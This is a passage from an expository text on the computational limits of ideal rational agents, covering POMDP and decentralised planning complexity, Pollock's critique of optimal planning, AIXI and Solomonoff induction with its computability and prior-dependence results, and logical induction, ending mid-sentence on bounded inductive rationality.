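For the tiger problem with $\beta = 0.95$, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 takes about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs. With ten hidden states and the same rewards, covering all beliefs would take more than $10^{39}$. Point-based solvers have nevertheless handled large robotics problems, such as a game of laser tag in which the robot must find an opponent. They concentrate on beliefs that come up when the agent acts sensibly, and these may occupy a very small part of the space. But Golowich and colleagues show by example that even an observable POMDP can have reachable beliefs so scattered that covering them all takes exponentially many points. Their algorithm avoids this by being accurate on average over histories instead of at every reachable belief.

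### Two agents with separate signals

Planning is harder still for a team, even when its members share the same goal. In a decentralised POMDP, two or more agents act at the same time and receive a joint reward, but each sees only its own signals. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), whose main result dates from the early 2000s, proves that planning with a deadline in this setting is NEXP-complete. Since P and NEXP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. With three or more agents, the problem is equally hard even if their signals together determine the state.

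A map-colouring game shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Take the map with $2^n$ countries that illustrated NEXP. A referee names one country to each of two players, who can't communicate, and each replies with one of three colours. If the countries are the same, the colours must match, and if they share a border, the colours must differ. The players can be certain of winning only if they have agreed in advance on a correct colouring of the entire map. (A complete proof needs more machinery, because the POMDP must list its states and so can't have one for every pair of countries.)

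A single agent can choose its action after each history separately, because only its current belief matters. In a team, one agent's best action after a signal depends on what its partner would do after every signal the partner might have received. The planner therefore has to choose both agents' policies together, and each policy is an exponentially long table of actions. An agent that forgets its own signals has a similar problem coordinating with its later self.

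*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A channel that made all signals public would restore a common belief state, and the team could again be treated as a single agent. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they considered. The two findings are compatible if messages are penalized or limited, because the team must then also decide when a message is worth sending.

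Goldman and Zilberstein also identify restrictions that lower the complexity, in some cases to P. They consider agents whose actions don't affect one another's local states and whose signals are independent, such as two rovers exploring different valleys for a shared score. They give polynomial-time algorithms that find an optimal plan for two classes of such problems in which the agents try to reach specific goals.

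### Whether to look for an optimal plan at all

The philosopher John Pollock thought that searching for optimal plans was a mistake. In *Against Optimality*, he imagines an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Going to office 1 has the higher expected value. But going to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than just going to office 1, and going to office 1 and then recharging is better still. A planner can nearly always improve a plan of limited scope by adding steps towards an unrelated goal, so no such plan is optimal. If rationality allowed only optimal plans, the robot could adopt none of these.

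The obvious reply is to compare only universal plans, which cover everything the agent might do for the rest of its existence. Pollock accepts that these can be compared but argues that no agent could construct one. An agent that distinguishes 300 yes-or-no properties would need an instruction for each of $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) situations.

Pollock adds an example with 300 blocks on a table, each greasy with probability 1/2. Pressing a block's button costs \$2 and removes the block for certain if it is dry, but only with probability 0.1 if it is greasy. The agent earns \$100 for each block removed. It has 300 chances to press a button and can pay \$1 between presses to look at the table. As a POMDP, the problem has $2^{600}$ states and more than $10^{744}$ reachable beliefs. Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the optimal plan, which is to press every button once and never look.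 None of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed could solve it.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than Pollock's. Pressing a new button is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53 dollars. A block that is still there after one press must be greasy, so a second press is worth only 8 dollars. Once we notice that the blocks can be valued separately, these two values are enough to find the optimal plan, and the number of beliefs doesn't matter. So an optimal plan can exist and be easy to find even when no program could list the situations it covers. The hardness theorems make a stronger case against optimality as a general target because they apply to every method, not just explicit lists.

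In Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, the agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan, and adopts a new plan if doing so raises the master plan's expected value. Thirty ten-step plans make a master plan of only 300 instructions, but computing its expected value exactly can still be intractable, since *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even evaluating a given small policy is PP-complete. However, a program that can simulate the world from its current belief can estimate the value by running the plan many times in simulation, just as it can estimate probabilities in a Bayesian network without evidence.

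Each comparison then takes little computation, but the sequence of improvements is not guaranteed to lead to a good plan. An agent that considered the insurer's contracts A and B one at a time would still reject both. Under Pollock's rule, the agent would accept the pair only if it happened to consider them as a single plan.

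## AIXI, an agent for every computable environment

A planner for a POMDP starts with a description of how the world works, but an agent in an unfamiliar world must learn the rules while it acts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the most general ideal for this situation. It assumes only that some program could generate what the agent sees. AIXI makes predictions using a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and chooses actions that maximise expected reward.

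### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the symbols so far. Let $U$ be a universal machine, a Turing machine that can run any program. Solomonoff's prior gives a string $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add unread bits to a shorter one.) $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with $x$ when fair coin tosses supply its program. The predicted probability that the next symbol is $b$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$.

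Suppose a 20-bit program prints 0101… forever, and a 35-bit program prints the same first thousand digits and then only zeros. After a thousand digits both fit the data, but the first has $2^{15}$ times the weight of the second, so if these are the only two programs considered, the odds that the pattern continues are about 33,000 to one.

If a program of $K$ bits describes the true source, the expected squared errors of all the predictions add up to at most $K \ln 2$, however long the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program the total is at most 693, so large errors must eventually become rare. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves the bound for sequences that depend on an agent's actions as well.

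### The choice rule

At each step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Its choice is

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\dots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it is a hypothesis about the world. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and produce the imagined future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. The bracket is the total reward in that future, and $m$ is how many steps the agent looks ahead. The alternating sums and maximisations are the Bellman equation written out in full.

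Looking ahead makes the agent explore when it expects to gain more from the information later than it gives up now to get it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the theory, gives an example that we adapt here to a commuter choosing between two roads. Each road has a fixed travel time, equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes. The commuter tries the first road and finds that it takes 20 minutes. The second has an expected time of 25 minutes, so a commuter who minimises only the next journey never tries it. But after trying it, the commuter can keep using whichever road is faster, which takes an expected 17.5 minutes per journey. With four journeys left, trying the second road gives an expected total of 77.5 minutes, compared with 80 for staying on the first.

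Shane Legg and Hutter also derived a measure of intelligence from AIXI. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of this measure, and that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

### Why no program can do this

An agent that always won bets on whether a given program ever stops would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Suppose a program $H$ could always tell whether program $p$ stops when given input $x$. Then a programmer could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program $p$, uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own text, and then runs forever if $p$ would stop and stops if $p$ would run forever. When given its own text, $D$ would stop if and only if it ran forever, which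 is a contradiction, so $H$ can't exist.

The halting bet shows that no program can choose correctly in every case, but it doesn't quite show that AIXI is uncomputable. AIXI only considers worlds that a program could generate, and no program could settle all these bets, because it would never learn that a program being bet on runs forever. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove separately that AIXI is uncomputable in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

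No program can compute AIXI's choices. Suppose one did. Another program could then simulate it and act as a hostile environment, giving no reward while the agent makes the predicted choices and the maximum reward forever once it deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's prior. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so after enough steps without reward its expected reward falls below $w$. But the hostile environment has predicted everything correctly, so its weight is still at least $w$, and deviating is worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices. The proof works for every choice of universal machine.

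### How far from computable each part is

Some uncomputable quantities can be approximated and others can't. Leike and Hutter work out where AIXI's components stand.

| What the agent needs | Level | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| The prior $M(x)$ | Computable from below | Print lower bounds that rise towards the true value |
| The probability of the next symbol | Limit computable | Print guesses that converge, with errors in either direction |
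| An exactly optimal action | At most one level above limit computable | No known method makes the choice settle in every case |
| An action within $\varepsilon$ of optimal | Limit computable | Settle on a good action at some unknown time |
| The same, in a known computable environment | Computable | Finish and announce the answer |

A program can approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. The total never falls, but at any point some slow program may still add to it. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as it converges.

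Exact optimality is harder because two actions may have the same value. Their estimates may then overtake each other forever, and a program that always picks the action with the highest current estimate may never settle on one. An agent that accepts a small loss can keep its choice until another action's estimate is clearly higher. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely many times.

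For a programmer, limit computability means that the approximation eventually becomes good enough, but there is no general way to tell how long to run it. If there were, the quantity would be computable. Discounted planning in a known POMDP doesn't have this problem, so the uncomputability of approximate AIXI comes from learning an unknown world.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. Near-optimal AIXI meets this requirement, though for some universal machines computing it is still as hard as solving the halting problem.

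The near-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable only because Hutter's definition of value was changed to count every reward received. Some programs in the mixture eventually stop printing, as if the world had ended, and the older definition ignored all rewards in such futures. If one action gives a reward of 1 before the world ends, and another gives 0.01 before an endless future without rewards, the older definition ranks the second higher. The new definition sensibly ranks the first higher. Under the older definition, even the near-optimal version is not limit computable for some universal machines.

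Decision theory also allows utilities that aren't sums of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity roughly means that the distant future can make only a small difference to utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if first pressing a button at step $t$ gives utility $1 - 1/t$ and never pressing it gives 0, then waiting one more step before pressing is always better, so no policy is best.

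Researchers often treat the end of a program's output as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst continuation. If a utility function is non-negative and can be approximated from below, the value of this agent's best policy can also be approximated from below. This isn't always true under the death interpretation.

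### Searching all short programs

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. Since a bad program could output a huge estimate, AIXI*tl* uses only programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward. It searches for these proofs once, at the start, and then at each step takes the action with the highest guaranteed reward.

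AIXI*tl* is computable in principle, as exhaustive search is, but each action takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If programs are limited to $l = 100$ bits, or about thirteen characters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ of them. Even if each ran for a single step, a machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need 40,000 years to choose one action.

AIXI*tl* can also fail because it relies on proofs. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a universal machine for which the proof system can't establish the guarantees AIXI*tl* needs, so the agent never acts. Wyeth and Hutter note that whether AIXI*tl* converges to AIXI depends on the strength of its proof system.

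Neither agent helps with problems that are hard only because they require a lot of search. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges this for the travelling salesman problem. If the map is known, the ideal agent finds the shortest tour by checking every possible tour internally. Using AIXI for this replaces an NP-hard problem with an uncomputable one.

### Context trees and simulated futures

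In 2009 Veness and colleagues built the first version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. This version, now usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit of the agent's history from the most recent bits. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might also use earlier bits if the last bit was 1.

There are about 210 billion such trees of depth six or less, yet a program can average over all of them exactly. For each context, it stores the probability $P_{\text{stop}}$ that its own counts give to the bits seen there, and combines this with the results for the two contexts that are one bit longer:

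$$P = \tfrac12 P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac12 P_0 P_1.$$

A new bit affects only the contexts that match the recent history, so at depth six the program updates seven numbers. The halving at each branch gives larger trees less weight, which preserves some of Solomonoff's preference for simple explanations.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from this model and concentrates on actions that have done well so far. On a $4 \times 4$ grid, a full search twelve steps ahead would have to check 69 billion futures, but 500 simulations per move were enough for near-optimal play.

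Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games whose rules it didn't know. It first acted largely at random to gather experience and then played 5,000 steps without forced exploration. The table shows some of the results.

| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per move | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Tiger problem, where the agent must stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
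| Finding a corner of a $4 \times 4$ grid without seeing | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, the agent scored slightly above the best possible long-run average of about 1.08 per step, and the excess was luck. In Kuhn poker, the best achievable average is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two other learning programs on every game in the comparison.

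The games mostly tested learning. A much cruder planner, which simulated each first action followed by random moves, did almost as well with the same learned model on nearly every game. The exception was the tiger problem with a chair, where the cruder planner averaged −0.97. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting, so it has to listen, then stand up, then open a door.

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent saw only nearby walls and hints of food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

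Veness and colleagues acknowledged that context trees couldn't handle real images or sound. They also had to add random exploration by hand, because AIXI explores for the long-term benefits of information, and a planner that looks four steps ahead misses most of them. Modern language models approximate Solomonoff induction more loosely than context trees do, but they are far more capable.

### Dependence on the universal machine

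The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of $U$. The choice matters little for prediction in the long run. One universal machine can simulate another using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes the bound on errors only by a constant.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. Suppose the policy is to do nothing, and rewards average between 0 and 1. The prior can assign 99 per cent of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever after any other action. It divides the rest among all the other environments. As long as the agent does nothing, the first environment makes the same predictions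 as the others combined, so the evidence never lowers its probability. Any other action then has an expected average reward of at most 0.01, and an agent that expects more than this from doing nothing will never try one.

In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can get stuck with a policy that gets one bit in three right, while random guessing gets half. Veness and colleagues wrote that AIXI would quickly learn an accurate model and then act optimally. AIXI does quickly learn to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it can still act suboptimally because it may never learn what its other actions would do.

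The Legg–Hutter measure doesn't determine which universal machine AIXI should use, because the measure also depends on a choice of universal machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and when the measure uses certain machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever a rival policy first acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy's action forever and punishes the rival's.

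Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would rule out the dogmatic machine as contrived. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the method gives no stable ranking. Hutter had suggested requiring short translation programs to and from some reference machine. This leaves open how to choose the reference machine, and it may not exclude much. On a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01, imitating the reference machine takes only seven extra bits. The translation the other way is also short if the enforced policy is simple.

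One can also defend AIXI by pointing out that every Bayesian agent depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter say that their construction affects Bayesian agents generally if the prior can be chosen freely. AIXI still maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs, which is all that subjective decision theory requires. But anyone who defends AIXI this way gives up the more ambitious claim that one agent does well in every computable world.

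Forcing the agent to explore does more to rescue that claim. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value then tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a study of universal agents that model themselves as part of the world, mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

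Exploration is dangerous in worlds where mistakes are permanent. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions it expects to be disastrous. Its guarantee also compares the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit still satisfies the guarantee.

### Learning values without a model of the world

AIXI predicts the world and then plans. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that a universal agent does not need a model of the world. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, given its whole history. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally acts at random. With suitable settings, its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$, again measured from wherever the agent is.

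The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its own future rewards. That distribution depends on how AIQI behaves, which depends on its hypotheses. The known solution to this circularity uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that also allow such agents to reason about one another.

AIQI can choose badly when it learns by watching somebody else. Suppose a three-step task gives a reward of 1 if all three steps are right and 0 otherwise, while declining it gives 0.2. A clumsy demonstrator who starts the task gets all three steps right one time in ten. AIQI learns that starting gives an average reward of 0.1, so it declines, even though it could carry out all three steps correctly. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that the correct sequence gives a reward of 1.

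Kim and Lee also built a computable AIQI from context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. AIQI did better with the same computing time because it doesn't search before each move. To keep the running time manageable, they limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 40 simulations per move on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

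## Coherent beliefs about mathematical and logical facts

AIXI doesn't know which program generates its observations, but it knows what every program would print. Standard probability theory makes a similar assumption about logic. Its axioms give probability 1 to every tautology (a sentence that is true by its logical form alone), and if $A$ implies $B$, they require $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$. An agent with coherent probabilities is therefore at least as sure of every consequence of a belief as of the belief itself, however long the derivation. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

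*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer whose output we can't predict. Its input may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, or it may be working out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, a calculation we haven't done. Bayes' rule describes how to learn about the coin by observation, but not how to learn about the digit by thinking. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

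The usual argument for coherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives a complicated tautology probability 0.9. It will then sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays \$1 if the sentence is true. Every ticket pays out, so the agent loses 10 cents on each one. The bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the philosopher Ellery Eells found immunity to Dutch books an implausibly strong requirement, because an agent that no bookmaker could exploit would have to know all of logic.

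### The cost of coherence

Formulas in propositional logic combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A program can check whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment of values to its variables, by trying them all. But this problem is coNP-complete, because a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no", such as an assignment that makes the formula false. If P ≠ NP, no tractable program can solve this problem for every formula.

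Keeping even a short list of probabilities coherent can be hard. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to rain, 0.6 to wind and 0.1 to both together. The probability of rain or wind would then have to be 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so no distribution fits. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding whether some distribution fits a given list is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because, if every clause of a 3-SAT formula is given probability 1, a distribution fits exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. It is also in NP, because if any distribution fits $m$ probabilities, one that uses at most $m + 1$ truth assignments does too. A program can check such a distribution quickly, even though the number of possible assignments is exponential.

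No program, however long it runs, can compute to arbitrary accuracy coherent probabilities that give 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. Suppose one could. The language of arithmetic can describe numbers and programs, so we could write a program $D$ that computes the probability of the sentence "$D$ prints 0" to within 1/4, then prints 1 if the result is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Since $D$ stops, arithmetic can prove what it prints. If $D$ prints 0, the sentence is a theorem and has probability 1, so the result was at least 3/4 and $D$ should have printed 1. If $D$ prints 1, the sentence's negation is a theorem and the sentence has probability 0, so the result was at most 1/4 and $D$ should have printed 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists.

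It is even harder to give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, including those that have no proof. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. These probabilities are therefore not even limit computable.

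Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir suggested requiring definable probabilities only for simple sentences about observations, since these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the numerals, so the agent loses the mathematical language it needs to state scientific hypotheses. They prefer to require probability 1 only for provable sentences. This makes the probabilities definable, but they remain uncomputable.

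### Bets on a distant digit

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that can receive either the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, or a guaranteed 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and then choose. Known methods take at least around $10^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{74}$ years on a machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second. If no feasible computation can predict the digit better than chance, the agent should value it at 0.5 and take the 0.6. But a coherent agent can't assign probability 0.5 to the digit being 1, because the digit's value follows from arithmetic.

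Leonard Savage himself raised this difficulty in 1967. Someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that took the cost of thinking into account.

In the same year, Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory of personal probability, in which an agent only has to respect the implications it has noticed. The agent may give the digit probability 0.5 until it works out the answer. If it later notices that $A$ implies $B$, it must make $B$ at least as probable as $A$. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that change through thinking alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that such estimates can't be expected to obey the axioms of probability, because obeying them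 takes computation.

Hacking's rule permits many foolish answers as well as the sensible one. An agent that has proved nothing about the digit may give it probability 0.99 of being 1. It may also be almost sure both that a program prints 0 and that the same program prints 1, as long as it hasn't noticed the conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open how to assign probabilities before the agent has a proof, which is when it needs them.

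### A market in sentences

Logical induction, their own proposal, weakens the Dutch book condition differently. It allows an agent to lose to a bookmaker who knows more logic, but requires that no polynomial-time betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from the agent while risking only a limited amount.

On each day $n$, the agent publishes a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\varphi$. A share in $\varphi$ is worth \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price acts as a probability. Meanwhile a deductive process, such as an automatic theorem prover, adds to a list of proved sentences. The list on day $n$, $D_n$, might contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

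A trader is a program that decides in time polynomial in $n$ how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell on day $n$, as a continuous function of the prices so far. To value its holdings before all the proofs are in, we consider every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with $D_n$ by propositional logic. If $T_i$ stands for the trades on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and $W(\cdot)$ for their value in world $W$, the trader exploits the market when the set

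$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is \$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. This market therefore isn't a logical inductor.

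Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ is, and shares cost 20 cents for $\varphi$ and 30 cents for $\psi$. Ten shares of each cost \$5. Once the theorem is proved, the 20 shares together are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

Prices and trades depend on each other, but the continuity condition ensures that prices can still balance. For example, if a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would balance its trades. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

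To find prices for a single trader, let $V$ be a list of possible prices and $T(V)[\varphi]$ the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the trader would buy at those prices (negative if it sells). Adjust each price by the rule

$$V(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\, \min(1,\, V(\varphi) + T(V)[\varphi])\big).$$

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays unchanged under this rule. At those prices the trader buys only at \$1 and sells only at zero, so it can't make a profit in any world. For example, a trader that buys $10(0.7 - p)$ shares at price $p$ does nothing at 70 cents, which is the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly wouldn't find it, since a starting price of 40 cents would jump to \$1, then to zero, and then back to \$1. The program instead tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the trader's possible gain on day $n$ to at most $2^{-n}$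 dollars, which keeps the trader's total gain below \$1.

The program combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists them and lets the $k$th start on day $k$. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget $b = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, scales down the copy's trades so that it never loses more than $b$ dollars, and gives it a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. Together, the weighted copies can lose at most \$2. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. That copy's unlimited gains would outweigh the losses of the rest, so the combined trader would also exploit the market. But the program sets prices at which the combined trader gains less than \$1 in total, so no trader in the list exploits the market.

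### What a logical inductor learns

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Coherent probabilities for arithmetic are therefore limit computable, although no program can compute them.

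More strongly, a logical inductor can recognise patterns long before the proofs arrive. If a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$, then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for input $n$ is to run it. Writing "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$" takes little time, so the price of this sentence on day $n$ approaches \$1, even if the run takes $2^n$ days. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the profit and repeat.

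If no trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns the probability that Savage's bettor needed. The price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, and the price of "this binary digit is a 1" approaches 50 cents.

Its prices are also calibrated in the long run, provided the share of true sentences settles down. Among sentences priced close to 80 cents on their assigned day, that share would settle at about 80 per cent. It might never settle if, for example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π decides whether each whole block is true. The right price for each sentence is then 50 cents, but after a long block of true sentences, an agent that charged 50 cents will appear to have been badly wrong.

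A logical inductor also makes reasonable bets about whether programs stop, within limits. If a program never stops but arithmetic can't prove this, the price of "it stops" stays above zero forever. But for any computable function $f$, the price on day $n$ of "it stops within $f(n)$ steps" tends to zero. Sentences about the market's own prices cause no paradox. For example, the price on day $n$ of "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 80 cents" tends to 80 cents.

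Traders can contribute partial knowledge, since a trader that detects one inconsistency need not make predictions about anything else. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) obtains similar results for predicting bit sequences. If every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it and the other bits follow no computable rule, ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition. Kusum's predictor learns it and is calibrated on every sequence, but it relies on a reflective oracle, which no ordinary program can replace.

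### How long learning takes

All these guarantees concern an infinite sequence of days. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion does not restrict what the agent believes in its first trillion days. "Timely" learning means only that after some unspecified day, the price of the $n$th sentence is close to the right value by day $n$.

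No general method can compute when that day comes. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence $\varphi$ and any $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price would stay above $1 - \varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ were a theorem. To decide whether $\varphi$ is a theorem, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a later day on which the price was $1 - \varepsilon$ or less, which would show that $\varphi$ is not a theorem. We would run this second search for smaller and smaller values of $\varepsilon$. If $\varphi$ has no proof, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always finish, which is impossible because provability in arithmetic is undecidable.

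The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it has to search through lists of prices for a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say it isn't intended for practical use, but suggest that a small market of very fast traders, with approximate prices, might work in a limited domain. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of the computation it needs for a particular task.

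A logical inductor can't have every property that philosophers have wanted. Gaifman's condition requires that an agent become certain of a general law of arithmetic once it has seen all the law's instances. No computable process can satisfy this condition and also converge to coherent probabilities. For example, a logical inductor may become sure of each particular calculation that it doesn't derive a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

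### From beliefs to choices

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests that an agent could use a logical inductor's price as its confidence that another program will cooperate, before it has found a proof. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that maximising expected utility with such prices fails because the agent also has to judge what would happen if it chose differently. Once it is nearly sure that it won't take an option, the probability of a good result given that option is a ratio of two numbers near zero, and the market does little to keep that ratio sensible. Choosing at random now and then would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require it.

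Logical omniscience can also be inconsistent with optimal choice. In one example, an agent chooses between two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it should take the second. If it knew it would take the second option, that option would be worth 0, so it should take the first. No deterministic agent can therefore be both logically omniscient and optimal on this problem.

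Their theory of bounded inductive rationality doesn't use probabilities. In each round $t$, the agent picks one of a finite set of options, estimates its reward as $e_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards that the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ in each round. The agent considers all hypotheses that run within some time limit, and it has to meet two conditions.

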